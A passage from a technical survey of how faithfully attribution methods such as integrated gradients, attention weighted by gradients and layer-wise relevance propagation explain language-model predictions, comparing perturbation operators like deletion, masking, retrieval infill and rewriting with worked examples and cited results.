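Σᵢ IGᵢ = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

At each point on the path, the output changes by the sum of each input's movement times its gradient. These changes must add up to the total change in output, so if a model gives a review a probability of 0.90 and the baseline 0.50, the token scores add up to 0.40. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum and using more points if it doesn't match the change in output.

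Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. The Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Scores can therefore add up to the right total and still be a poor guide to how removing a word would change the output.

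### Choosing a baseline and a path

The choice of baseline can change the scores just as much. Sarpong and Commey multiply two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input already equals its baseline value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both sets of scores are correct relative to their baselines.

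For images, a common baseline is a black picture, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros, although they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input to a text model. They justify this by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Another option is the padding token, which developers use to fill out short texts. If a model was trained on masked text, a mask token is closer to its training inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes such a model, Steerling-8B, which learns to represent a position with no information during training.

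Even with a sensible baseline, gradients at the points between the baseline and the input may be unreliable. Only tokens in the model's vocabulary have embeddings, so a straight line from "good" to the padding token passes through points that are not the embedding of any token, and the model was never trained on such inputs.

In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) measured how far the points along an integrated gradients path were from the nearest real word and designed paths that stay closer. With BERT on short film reviews, one of their paths reduced the average distance from 0.302 to 0.249 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.237 to 0.292. They report better results than integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on IMDB reviews, where the same kind of path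 reduced the distance from 0.708 to 0.484 but comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.198. Staying near real words seems to improve comprehensiveness, but other factors must also affect it.

The standard path also moves every word towards the baseline at once, so halfway along it the model receives a half-erased sentence. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) instead moves one word at a time and leaves the others in place. By completeness, the scores for that word's embedding add up to the fall in output when the baseline replaces that word alone. That sum equals the word's leave-one-out score with replacement, which takes only one extra run of the model per word to compute.

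### Why a gradient can misjudge a deletion

A gradient describes an infinitesimal change, while deleting a word is a large one. The two can disagree because the slope may change along the way and because words affect each other. An invented model of the phrase "not good" has both problems. Let *n* and *g* be the strengths of "not" and "good", where 0 means absent and 1 means fully present. The model's score for the negative class is:

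*N* = *g* × (2 × min(1, 2*n*) − 1)

*N* is 1 with both words present and falls to −1 when "not" is removed, so the model then favours the positive class. But "not" reaches its full effect at half strength, so weakening it slightly from full strength doesn't change *N*.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
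| Leave-one-out | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Input × gradient gives "not" no importance, although deleting it reverses the prediction. Integrated gradients gives "not" and "good" equal importance. Leave-one-out ranks "not" first, but its scores don't predict the effect of deleting both words. The scores sum to 3, whereas deleting both words lowers *N* by only 1, because "not" has no effect without a "good" to negate.

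No formula that gives each feature a single score can represent all the interactions between features. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied, including leave-one-out, can predict the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly. In their experiments, leave-one-out was best at finding a few individually important features, while integrated gradients was better at capturing the combined effect of many.

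In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this kind of error inside language models. They changed a word in a prompt and recorded how one internal component, such as an attention head, responded. They then copied that response into a run on the original prompt and compared the true effect on the output with the gradient's estimate. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most influential components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient's estimate, which was too low by a factor of 4.4.

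Most of the error came from curvature, meaning that the gradient itself changes as the component changes. Zhang and Wang's correction estimates this with a second backward pass:

change in *S* ≈ ∇*S* · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

The matrix *H* measures how quickly each entry of the gradient changes. The correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the other, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the change was too large for the approximation. It also wouldn't help with the saturation example, because the slope and curvature are both zero at *x* = 2. Zhang and Wang changed internal components rather than deleting words, so their percentages don't apply directly to deletion. But deletion is also a large change, so it should produce the same kinds of errors.

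### Weighting attention by gradients

Gradients can also correct some of the weaknesses of attention. The general idea is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight:

*score*ᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × ∂*S*/∂αᵢⱼ

Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient estimates how far the output would fall if token *i* stopped attending to token *j*. Suppose a head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with gradients of −0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. The scores are −0.30, 0.30 and 0.02. The first token gets the most attention but counts against the prediction, and the second token supports it most.

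The product also takes value vectors into account. The attention step adds up the vectors αᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ to produce *output*ᵢ, so the chain rule gives:

αᵢⱼ × ∂*S*/∂αᵢⱼ = (αᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ) · ∂*S*/∂*output*ᵢ

An attention sink with a very short value vector therefore scores close to zero, however much attention it receives, and so does a head that the output doesn't depend on. Because the gradient is computed for a particular output, the scores for "positive" and "negative" can differ, which isn't possible with attention rollout.

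Developers still have to decide whether to keep negative scores and how to combine heads and layers. Grad-ELLM, a method for text generators, also combines attention with gradients. These combinations keep some problems from both sources, since the gradient can still saturate and a token's position in later layers already contains information from other tokens. Even so, combining attention with gradients did much better than raw attention in the faithfulness violation test.

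### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes the backward pass. It treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and passes it back through the model to the tokens. At each step, LRP divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. This is meant to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer.

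Ancona and colleagues showed that a basic version of LRP is equivalent to input × gradient with one change. Wherever the model applies a nonlinear function *f* to a number *z*, the backward pass uses the ratio *f*(*z*)/*z* instead of the slope of *f* at *z*. For example, tanh flattens out near 1, so its slope at *z* = 3 is only 0.01, and input × gradient would give 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The ratio is 0.33, which gives 3 × 0.33 ≈ 1.0, matching tanh's output.

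This doesn't always remove saturation. For the common function max(0, *z*), the ratio equals the slope, so LRP gives the same scores as input × gradient, including a score of 0 for *x* in the earlier saturation example.

Attention creates a further difficulty because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the text. One variant of LRP, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between weights and values, then carries the weights' share back through softmax to the queries and keys. Another variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values.

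*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split can depend on how a programmer writes the calculation. For example, multiplying 2, 3 and 4 gives 24. If the computer multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive relevance of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

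You et al. then compared both variants with leave-one-out on BERT models trained to classify film reviews. They also removed tokens in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant. The removal gap in the table is how much higher the model's output stayed when the least relevant tokens were removed first, so a larger gap is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, short reviews | Removal gap, short reviews | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, IMDB |
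|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on short reviews, but the two methods agreed with it about equally well on IMDB. Most of the difference on short reviews came from the later layers. Treating the attention weights as fixed in only the last six of BERT's 12 layers gave a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for only the first six. You et al. conclude that passing relevance through softmax is a major source of error.

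That conclusion depends on using leave-one-out as the standard. On short reviews, AttnLRP had a slightly larger removal gap than CP-LRP, and both beat leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did much worse than either on IMDB, although the removal test there took out blocks of 16 tokens, which doesn't suit a method that scores tokens individually. Evidently, a method can agree more closely with single deletions without better predicting the effect of larger ones.

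The near-zero correlations for integrated gradients may also be misleading. You et al. scaled each set of scores to sum to 1. If they did this by dividing by the total, a negative total would have reversed the sign of every score, and positive and negative correlations could have cancelled out in the average. But the small removal gaps suggest integrated gradients did poorly here anyway.

### What each method costs

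On one example, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues timed a forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) at 0.069 seconds and a backward pass at 0.027 seconds. The backward pass was fast because it computed gradients only for the inputs, not for the model's parameters. The times below assume that every forward and backward pass takes this long and that the passes run one after another.

| Method | Passes | Time |
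|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, input × gradient, attention × gradient or LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.1 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 20 points | 20 forward, 20 backward | 1.9 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 300 points | 300 forward, 300 backward | 29 seconds |
| Leave-one-out, 122 tokens | 123 forward | 8.5 seconds |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Integrated gradients can therefore take more computation than leave-one-out on a short text, but it usually takes less on a long one because the number of points doesn't have to grow with the number of tokens.

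Every gradient method takes more computation on generated text, because each output token being explained needs its own backward pass. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reduces the number of separate passes by processing several output tokens in a batch.

The extra computation for integrated gradients doesn't reliably produce a better ranking. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared, but in Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients with 20 points clearly beat a single input × gradient pass in only one of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

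## What deletion, masking and retrieval infill do to the input

There are several ways to remove a word from a text, and each changes something besides the information in that word. The table shows how the main perturbation operators change the sentence "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" when applied to the rationale, "gorgeous" and "seductive". The replacement words in the last two rows are invented examples.

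| Operator | What the model receives | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | a witty movie | The text shrinks from five words to three, and "movie" moves from fifth place to third |
| Mask or unknown token | a (mask) witty (mask) movie | Length and positions stay the same, but two symbols appear that ordinary text doesn't contain |
| Zeroed attention | the full sentence, but no token can attend to the two words | Positions stay the same, with gaps between the remaining words |
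| Retrieval infill | a the witty walked movie | Length stays the same, but the grammar breaks and the new words have meanings of their own |
| Rewriting by a second model | a tedious witty lifeless movie | Length and grammar survive, but the new words support the opposite label |

Zeroing attention to tokens is close to deleting them. The remaining tokens receive no information from the hidden ones, but they keep their original positions.

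The side effects also depend on the test. This example is a comprehensiveness test, and deletion happens to leave an ordinary phrase. A sufficiency test would keep only the rationale, "gorgeous seductive". If the rationale is 20% of a 200-word review, a sufficiency test perturbs 160 words and a comprehensiveness test perturbs 40, so any damage from the operator itself is likely to be greater in sufficiency tests.

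### Different definitions of "missing"

Most models have no way to mark a word as missing, so the tester has to invent one. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 explanation methods that remove features and describes how each one removes them. It represents removal as a function *F* that must depend only on the kept features and should normally match the model's usual output when nothing is removed.

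Write *f* for the model, *k* for the kept tokens and *U* for whatever fills the removed positions. E stands for an average. Four of their definitions matter most for text:

| Meaning of "missing" | Formula | Nearest text operator |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed default value *r* | *F*(*k*) = *f*(*k*, *r*) | Mask token, unknown token or a vector of zeros |
| Any value found in the data | *F*(*k*) = E[*f*(*k*, *U*)] | Retrieval infill |
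| Any value that fits the kept tokens | *F*(*k*) = E[*f*(*k*, *U*) given *k*] | Filling the gaps with a language model |
| A value the model learned to treat as missing | *F*(*k*) = *f*(*k*, *r*) ≈ *p*(label given *k*) | Masking, in a model trained on masked text |

Deletion doesn't fit any of these formulas because it changes the number of inputs, which the formulas keep fixed. It works for language models only because they accept texts of different lengths.

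This invented example shows how much a word's importance can depend on how the word is removed. A model gives "terribly good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the tester removes "good". Deletion leaves only "terribly", which the model scores at 0.08, so "good" has an importance of 0.87. Suppose that 40% of the words that follow "terribly" in the dataset are favourable and would score 0.95 in place of "good", while the other 60% are unfavourable and would score 0.05. Averaging over these words, which fit the context, gives 0.41 and an importance of 0.54. Suppose also that, of all words in the dataset, 10% are favourable, 10% are unfavourable, and 80% are neutral and would score 0.10. Averaging over all of them gives 0.18 and an importance of 0.77. All three importance values are valid, because each method compares "good" with a different alternative.

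Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over values that fit the context is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability, although it is hard to compute. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply this definition to one prompt token at a time. Their score for a token is:

*A* = log [ *P*(response given prompt) / *P*(response given prompt with that token unknown) ]

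The lower probability is a weighted average of the results from putting each token in the vocabulary into the gap. Each result is weighted by how likely the model considers that token, given the rest of the prompt. The prompt keeps its length and needs no mask token, but calculating the average directly takes a lot of computation even for a single position, because it has one term for every vocabulary entry.

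This definition can also understate how much a model relied on a word. If a prompt contains "San Francisco" and the tester removes "Francisco", the remaining context is usually enough to recover it, so the word gets a low score even if the model relied on it heavily.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

Perturbed text is often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the text the model was trained on. The model still returns a probability for an input such as "gorgeous seductive" or a row of mask tokens, but its training did not determine what that probability should be.

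Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a mask token, so every altered input is the same single mask. The training data never included this input, so the model's output for it depends largely on random starting values and training settings. Suppose two separately trained versions of the model both score "good" at 0.9, but one scores the mask at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. The importance of "good" is then 0.4 in the first version and 0.1 in the second, even though both could give every real word the same score.

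Hase and colleagues argue that scores from out-of-distribution inputs can mislead because people expect them to reflect what the model learned from its data, when they partly reflect chance features of the training run. The usual objection is that testers can't separate the effect of strange input from that of missing words. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing because, for a single trained model, it is clear that replacing the words caused the output to change. Their own argument is stronger because it explains why even a perfectly accurate measurement of the model's response can mislead.

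Hase and colleagues then compared five operators on BERT and RoBERTa, using ten trained copies of each model for each of two datasets. The datasets were SST-2, which contains short film-review sentences, and SNLI, the sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is based. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each operator and measured accuracy. Masking and zeroed attention preserved accuracy best. On SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.7 percentage points lower with deletion than with zeroed attention, and BERT's was up to 10.5 points lower when embeddings were replaced with zeros than with masking.

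The fifth operator averaged predictions over words that a language model proposed for the gaps. Its accuracy was often more than 10 points below the best operator's, although its text should have been the most natural. Accuracy may therefore be an imperfect measure of how strange an input is, because fluent replacements can also lower accuracy by introducing misleading words.

Masking probably did well because BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to fill in masked words. GPT-2 was pretrained to predict the next token, and masking affected it very differently. Basu and Chakraborty measured the win rates of GPT-2's attention and gradient rationales on 100 SST-2 examples. A rationale's win rate is the share of random token sets of equal size that it beats, so a rationale no better than chance should have a win rate of about 50%.

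| Operator | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| Unknown token | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| Padding token | 13.4% | 21.6% |

Attention looks moderately faithful under deletion but far worse than random under masking. The ranking of attention and gradient attributions also reverses. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low scores under masking to degenerate outputs and don't use masking in their main tests of text generators.

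Random noise alone would have moved the win rates towards 50%, so the cause must be more systematic. One possibility is ties. A rationale wins only if it scores strictly higher than the random set, so if masking makes the model give the same output whichever words remain, the comparisons count as losses. In that case, the 13% would be very weak evidence about attention.

### Retrieval infill, step by step

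Basu and Chakraborty use retrieval infill as an alternative that keeps the text at its original length without adding special symbols. In a sufficiency test, it works as follows:

1. Keep the rationale and mark every other position for replacement.
2. Collect candidate tokens from other examples in the same dataset. Leaving out the current example stops the operator from simply putting its own words back.
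3. Block tokens that indicate a label, such as strongly positive or negative words in a film-review dataset.
4. Sample a token from the remaining candidates for each marked position.
5. Run the model on the result, and do the same for random token sets of equal size.

In their example, the model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 of being positive and gives an empty input 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" under deletion gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the difference between the full and empty inputs. Retrieval infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which the model scores at 0.61, preserving only 39%. (A strict replacement would have five words, so the example slightly misstates how the operator works.)

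Retrieval infill reduces some of the problems of deletion because it preserves the input's length and uses only tokens from the dataset. The infilled text as a whole is still unusual, since the model was not trained on sentences like "gorgeous a seductive an".

Unlike deletion, infill adds words that can themselves affect the prediction. If the operator keeps "gorgeous" but inserts "boredom", the score may fall because of "boredom", making the rationale look less sufficient than it is. An inserted word that supports the original label can make the rationale look more sufficient than it is.

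Blocking label words can't fully solve this problem, especially when the label depends on how two texts relate. For example, "A man makes music" follows from "A man plays a guitar", but not if the operator replaces "man" with "dog" in only one of the sentences. A list of label words wouldn't include "dog", because the word doesn't indicate any label by itself.

Basu and Chakraborty audited three datasets for label-related tokens that their blocklist had missed:

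| Dataset | Tokens blocked | Tokens missed | Estimated chance of inserting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49 | 25 word pieces | 0.20% |
| AG News, a set of news items in four topics | 0 | 18 full words | 0.14% |
| e-SNLI | 13 | 9 prefixes | 0.06% |

The estimates assume four random draws from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. For SST-2, that gives 4 × 25 / 50,000 = 0.20%. But the operator draws from the dataset's text, where some words are much more common than others. A topic word in a news dataset is likely to appear far more often than once in 50,000 tokens.

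Most texts also need more than four draws. In a 40-token news item with a 20% rationale, the operator replaces 32 tokens. If the 18 missed words made up 0.5% of all tokens in the dataset, the chance of inserting at least one would be 1 − 0.995³² ≈ 15%, about a hundred times the published estimate. The 0.5% is hypothetical, chosen to show how strongly the result depends on the assumption.

In a more informative, direct check, Basu and Chakraborty examined the infilled text of 490 examples and found contamination in 3.7% of them, or about 18. The win rates of contaminated and clean examples differed by 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With only 18 contaminated examples, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Even so, a 3-point difference in 3.7% of examples would change the overall win rate by about 0.1 points.

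Leftover label words are therefore unlikely to explain large gaps between deletion and infill. But the audit counted only tokens associated with a label, so it doesn't measure how often words like "boredom" or "dog" affected the results.

### Rewriting with a second model

A language model can produce more natural replacements than random sampling. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained two Pythia models and GPT-J as editors that rewrite selected words so that the text fits a different label. During training, each editor learned to restore texts with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, given the correct label.

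The test starts by masking the 10% of tokens that an attribution method scores highest. The editor receives the masked text and the label that the tested model ranked second most likely, and fills in the gaps. If the tested model doesn't switch to another label, the tester masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%. The method that needs the least masking counts as the most faithful.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They fine-tuned one (trained it further) on each dataset. They used the other, which was instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions in general), without further training.

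To identify out-of-distribution inputs, they measured how improbable the text was under each version of Gemma. They set a threshold that only 1% of the original texts would exceed. The table gives the share of altered SST-2 texts above that threshold, as a range across six attribution methods, because the methods select different words to replace.

| Operator | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
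|---|---|---|
| Pythia editors | 0.4–1.4% | 0.7–2.6% |
| GPT-J editor | 0.4–2.4% | 5.2–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Zeroed attention | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Unknown token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |

For the instruction-tuned model, the editors produced far fewer unusual texts than any other operator. The pattern was the same on AG News, where 4.5–7.8% of the editors' texts were unusual, compared with 11.5–74.9% for deletion.

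On SST-2, deleting the words chosen by the gradient norm produced unusual text about 20% of the time, compared with 84% for the words chosen by input × gradient. This gap is a problem because comparing the two methods by deletion also measures how badly their choices damage the text.

The low figures for fine-tuned Gemma don't prove that the altered inputs were similar to the training data. The model almost never rated a sentence full of mask tokens as unusual, although such a sentence is clearly not a normal review. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general ability to model language, which is needed to detect odd text. The low figures may partly reflect that loss.

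The choice of operator also affected which attribution methods looked best. For each of 200 examples, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods by how much masking they needed, then compared the rankings across operators. All the operators gave similar rankings with fine-tuned Gemma. With the instruction-tuned version, the three editors still gave similar rankings, but the other operators' rankings did not closely match the editors' or one another's. This consistency favours the editors, but they were all trained on the same task in the same way, so they could share the same errors.

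The next table shows the mean share of tokens that had to be masked to change the label, averaged here over the three editors. Lower is better, and an example counts as 50% if its label never changed. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the outputs for many perturbed copies of the text.

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG News, instruction-tuned |
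|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Input × gradient | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random tokens | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

On film reviews, the gradient norm and leave-one-out beat random selection clearly for the fine-tuned model, but by much less for the instruction-tuned one. The 50% limit makes the difference look smaller than it is. With the GPT-J editor on SST-2, masking the words chosen by the gradient norm changed the fine-tuned model's label in 72.5% of examples, compared with 23.5% for random words.

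On AG News, no method changed the label in more than a quarter of examples for either model. Most of the averages there reflect the limit, so they can't separate the methods well. Integrated gradients did no better than random selection for the fine-tuned model on any dataset, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh averaged the gradients over only five points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed at least 20, so this may not be a fair test. The experiment also left out attention, so it can't show whether attention or gradients are more faithful.

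The gradient norm reflects the most influential small change to a token. The editor's task may favour it because the editor also searches for influential changes. For example, replacing a neutral word with "dreadful" could change the prediction even if the neutral word contributed nothing to it.

Rewriting also doesn't meet Covert and colleagues' definition of removal, because the editor receives a target label that depends on the model's output for the full text, including the words that were supposed to be missing. The editor is meant to introduce competing signals, which retrieval infill introduces as a side effect. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor might change the label by exploiting a shortcut in the tested model. The method requires a capable editor, which can be expensive to run on long texts, and they tested it only on classification.

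Later work also looks for realistic alterations, mainly to test explanations that models write in words. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to make the changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises unconstrained edits by language models because they often drift from natural data. It instead compares each input with real examples from the same dataset that differ in only a few features. This guarantees realistic inputs, but the datasets are tables with a fixed set of features. The approach would be hard to apply to individual tokens because two real film reviews rarely differ by only a few words.

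### Adapting the model to the perturbation

Another solution is to train the model on perturbed text so that such text is no longer unfamiliar to it. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This raised accuracy on perturbed text by up to 22.9 percentage points and almost eliminated the differences between operators, while lowering accuracy on ordinary text by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets.

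The additional training also changed how attribution methods compared. Hase and colleagues included LIME, a close relative of KernelSHAP, and integrated gradients. On SNLI with the standard model, LIME had a sufficiency score of 20.0 percentage points and integrated gradients had 43.8, where lower is better. After the additional training, the scores were 27.1 and 32.9, so LIME's lead shrank from about 24 points to 6.

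*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for testing and limits how much text the test removes. If the copy was trained with up to 10% of tokens missing, the test removes at most 10 tokens from a 100-token text. If the rationale has 40 tokens and the tester wants to remove half, F-Fidelity removes 10 of them at random instead of 20. It measures the resulting fall in accuracy and applies the same limit when removing tokens from outside the rationale.

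Removing only some of the tokens outside the rationale keeps the test close to the copy's training data but makes it less demanding. An ordinary sufficiency test shows whether the rationale is enough by itself, which removing 10 of the 60 tokens outside it can't show.

To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a set of attributions. A good test should rank the less noisy versions higher. On one image dataset, a standard removal test got the order badly wrong for one attribution method, while F-Fidelity got it mostly right. But on SST-2 and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the standard test already ranked the versions almost perfectly at individual rationale sizes, so these results give little evidence that F-Fidelity improves tests on text. The text results also came from an older type of network, and telling clean attributions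 from noisy ones is easier than comparing two real attribution methods.

The main objection to fine-tuning is that it produces a different model. Hase and colleagues raise this about an earlier approach that uses a separate evaluation model, because its results might not reflect how faithful an explanation is to the original model. Basu and Chakraborty make a similar point about F-Fidelity. They want to know whether an attribution is faithful to the deployed model, which retrieval infill leaves unchanged. Retrieval infill also takes minutes to run, while they estimate that F-Fidelity needs hours of fine-tuning for each configuration.

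The objection is reasonable because training on incomplete text could change which words a model relies on. A model trained on text where any word may be missing may learn to draw on several clues instead of one. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, the comprehensiveness of the best rationale found by random search fell by up to 24 points after the additional training. Their explanation is that out-of-distribution inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. But greater reliance on overlapping clues would also lower comprehensiveness, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the scores alone.

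Developers can avoid the mismatch by deploying the adapted model, as Hase and colleagues recommend, or by training on masked text from the start, as Steerling-8B's developers did. Neither option helps an auditor who has to explain a model already in use. The auditor can test the original model on inputs that may be unlike its training data, or test an adapted copy that may rely on different words in the input.

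## Scoring an attribution against random token sets

Testing the original model means giving it unusual inputs, which can disturb the output simply because they are unusual. An auditor can measure this effect by perturbing random tokens with the same operator. A faithful attribution should at least score better than randomly chosen tokens.

### Why a raw drop misleads

Removing almost any tokens changes a model's output. DeYoung and colleagues measured this effect with random token orderings, averaged over 10 runs. On their film reviews, keeping only random tokens lowered the prediction's probability by an average of 0.330. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, attention and random order both had a sufficiency of 0.122, so attention did no better than random order on this measure. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*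 (2026) reports the same problem in generated text, where keeping randomly chosen sentences degraded the output.

The size of a drop also depends on how many tokens the model relies on. *Normalized AOPC* illustrates this with two models that add up four features. The first gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A perfect attribution ranks the features by weight, and removing them in that order gives an average drop of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. A random order would average 0.625 in either model, so the lead over random differs too. But in both models the correct order gives a larger average drop than every other order, which is a good reason to count how many random choices an attribution beats.

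### The procedure

Basu and Chakraborty build their ICE framework on this idea. For each text, the test works as follows:

1. Take the top 20% of tokens by attribution score as the rationale *r*.
2. Record *s*(*x*), the probability of the model's prediction on the full text, and *s*(∅), the probability of the same prediction on an empty input.
3. Keep the rationale, perturb everything else, and record the new probability, *s*(*r*).
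4. Draw 50 random token sets of the same size from the same text, and treat each one the same way.
5. Compare the rationale's result with the 50 random results.

The comparison uses normalized score retention (NSR), the share of the prediction that survives:

NSR(*r*) = (*s*(*r*) − *s*(∅)) / (*s*(*x*) − *s*(∅))

Three statistics follow from it, where *M* is the number of random sets:

win rate = (random sets with a lower NSR than the rationale) / *M*

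effect size = (NSR of the rationale − mean NSR of the random sets) / (standard deviation of the random sets)

*p* = (1 + random sets with an NSR at least as high as the rationale's) / (*M* + 1)

The effect size is how many standard deviations a rationale's score is from the mean of the random sets. If the random sets average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.20, a rationale with an NSR of 0.79 has an effect size of 1.7. The *p*-value is the chance that a rationale no better than random would do at least this well.

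Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, rescaled scores using the model's output for an empty input. One of their models detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Human annotators had highlighted nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", yet this empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency, where 1 is perfect, because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty input. Rescaling gives an empty rationale a score of 0.

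### The film review

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" scores 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives:

| Operator | *s*(*r*) | NSR | Win rate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.72 | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 46 of 50 = 92% | 5/51 = 0.098 |
| Retrieval infill | 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 | 34 of 50 = 68% | 17/51 = 0.33 |

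The paper labels the 68% result "weakly faithful", although any result above 60% falls in its "faithful" band. Another version of the paper gives the infill win rate for this example as 44%, which would make the same highlights anti-faithful. The example is best read as an illustration of the method rather than a measurement.

The five-word text is also too short for the test to work well. The rationale is two words long, and five words contain only ten different pairs. About five of the fifty random draws will therefore be the rationale itself, which counts as a tie, not a win, so even the best possible pair would average a win rate of only 90%.

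*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that when a test covers every distinct possibility, the smallest *p*-value is one divided by the number of possibilities. This sentence has 10 pairs of words, so the smallest *p*-value is 1/10 and no pair could be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The problem shrinks quickly as texts get longer, since a 19-word sentence, the median length in *Normalized AOPC*'s main sample from SST-2, has 3,876 different sets of four words.

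### Small and negative denominators

NSR can fall outside its intended range of 0 to 1. If the model gives the full text 0.78 and the empty input 0.77, a rationale that scores 0.72 has an NSR of (0.72 − 0.77) / (0.78 − 0.77) = −5. A few such cases can dominate an average. They are likely whenever a model has a default answer, as Carton and colleagues' model did with "no attack".

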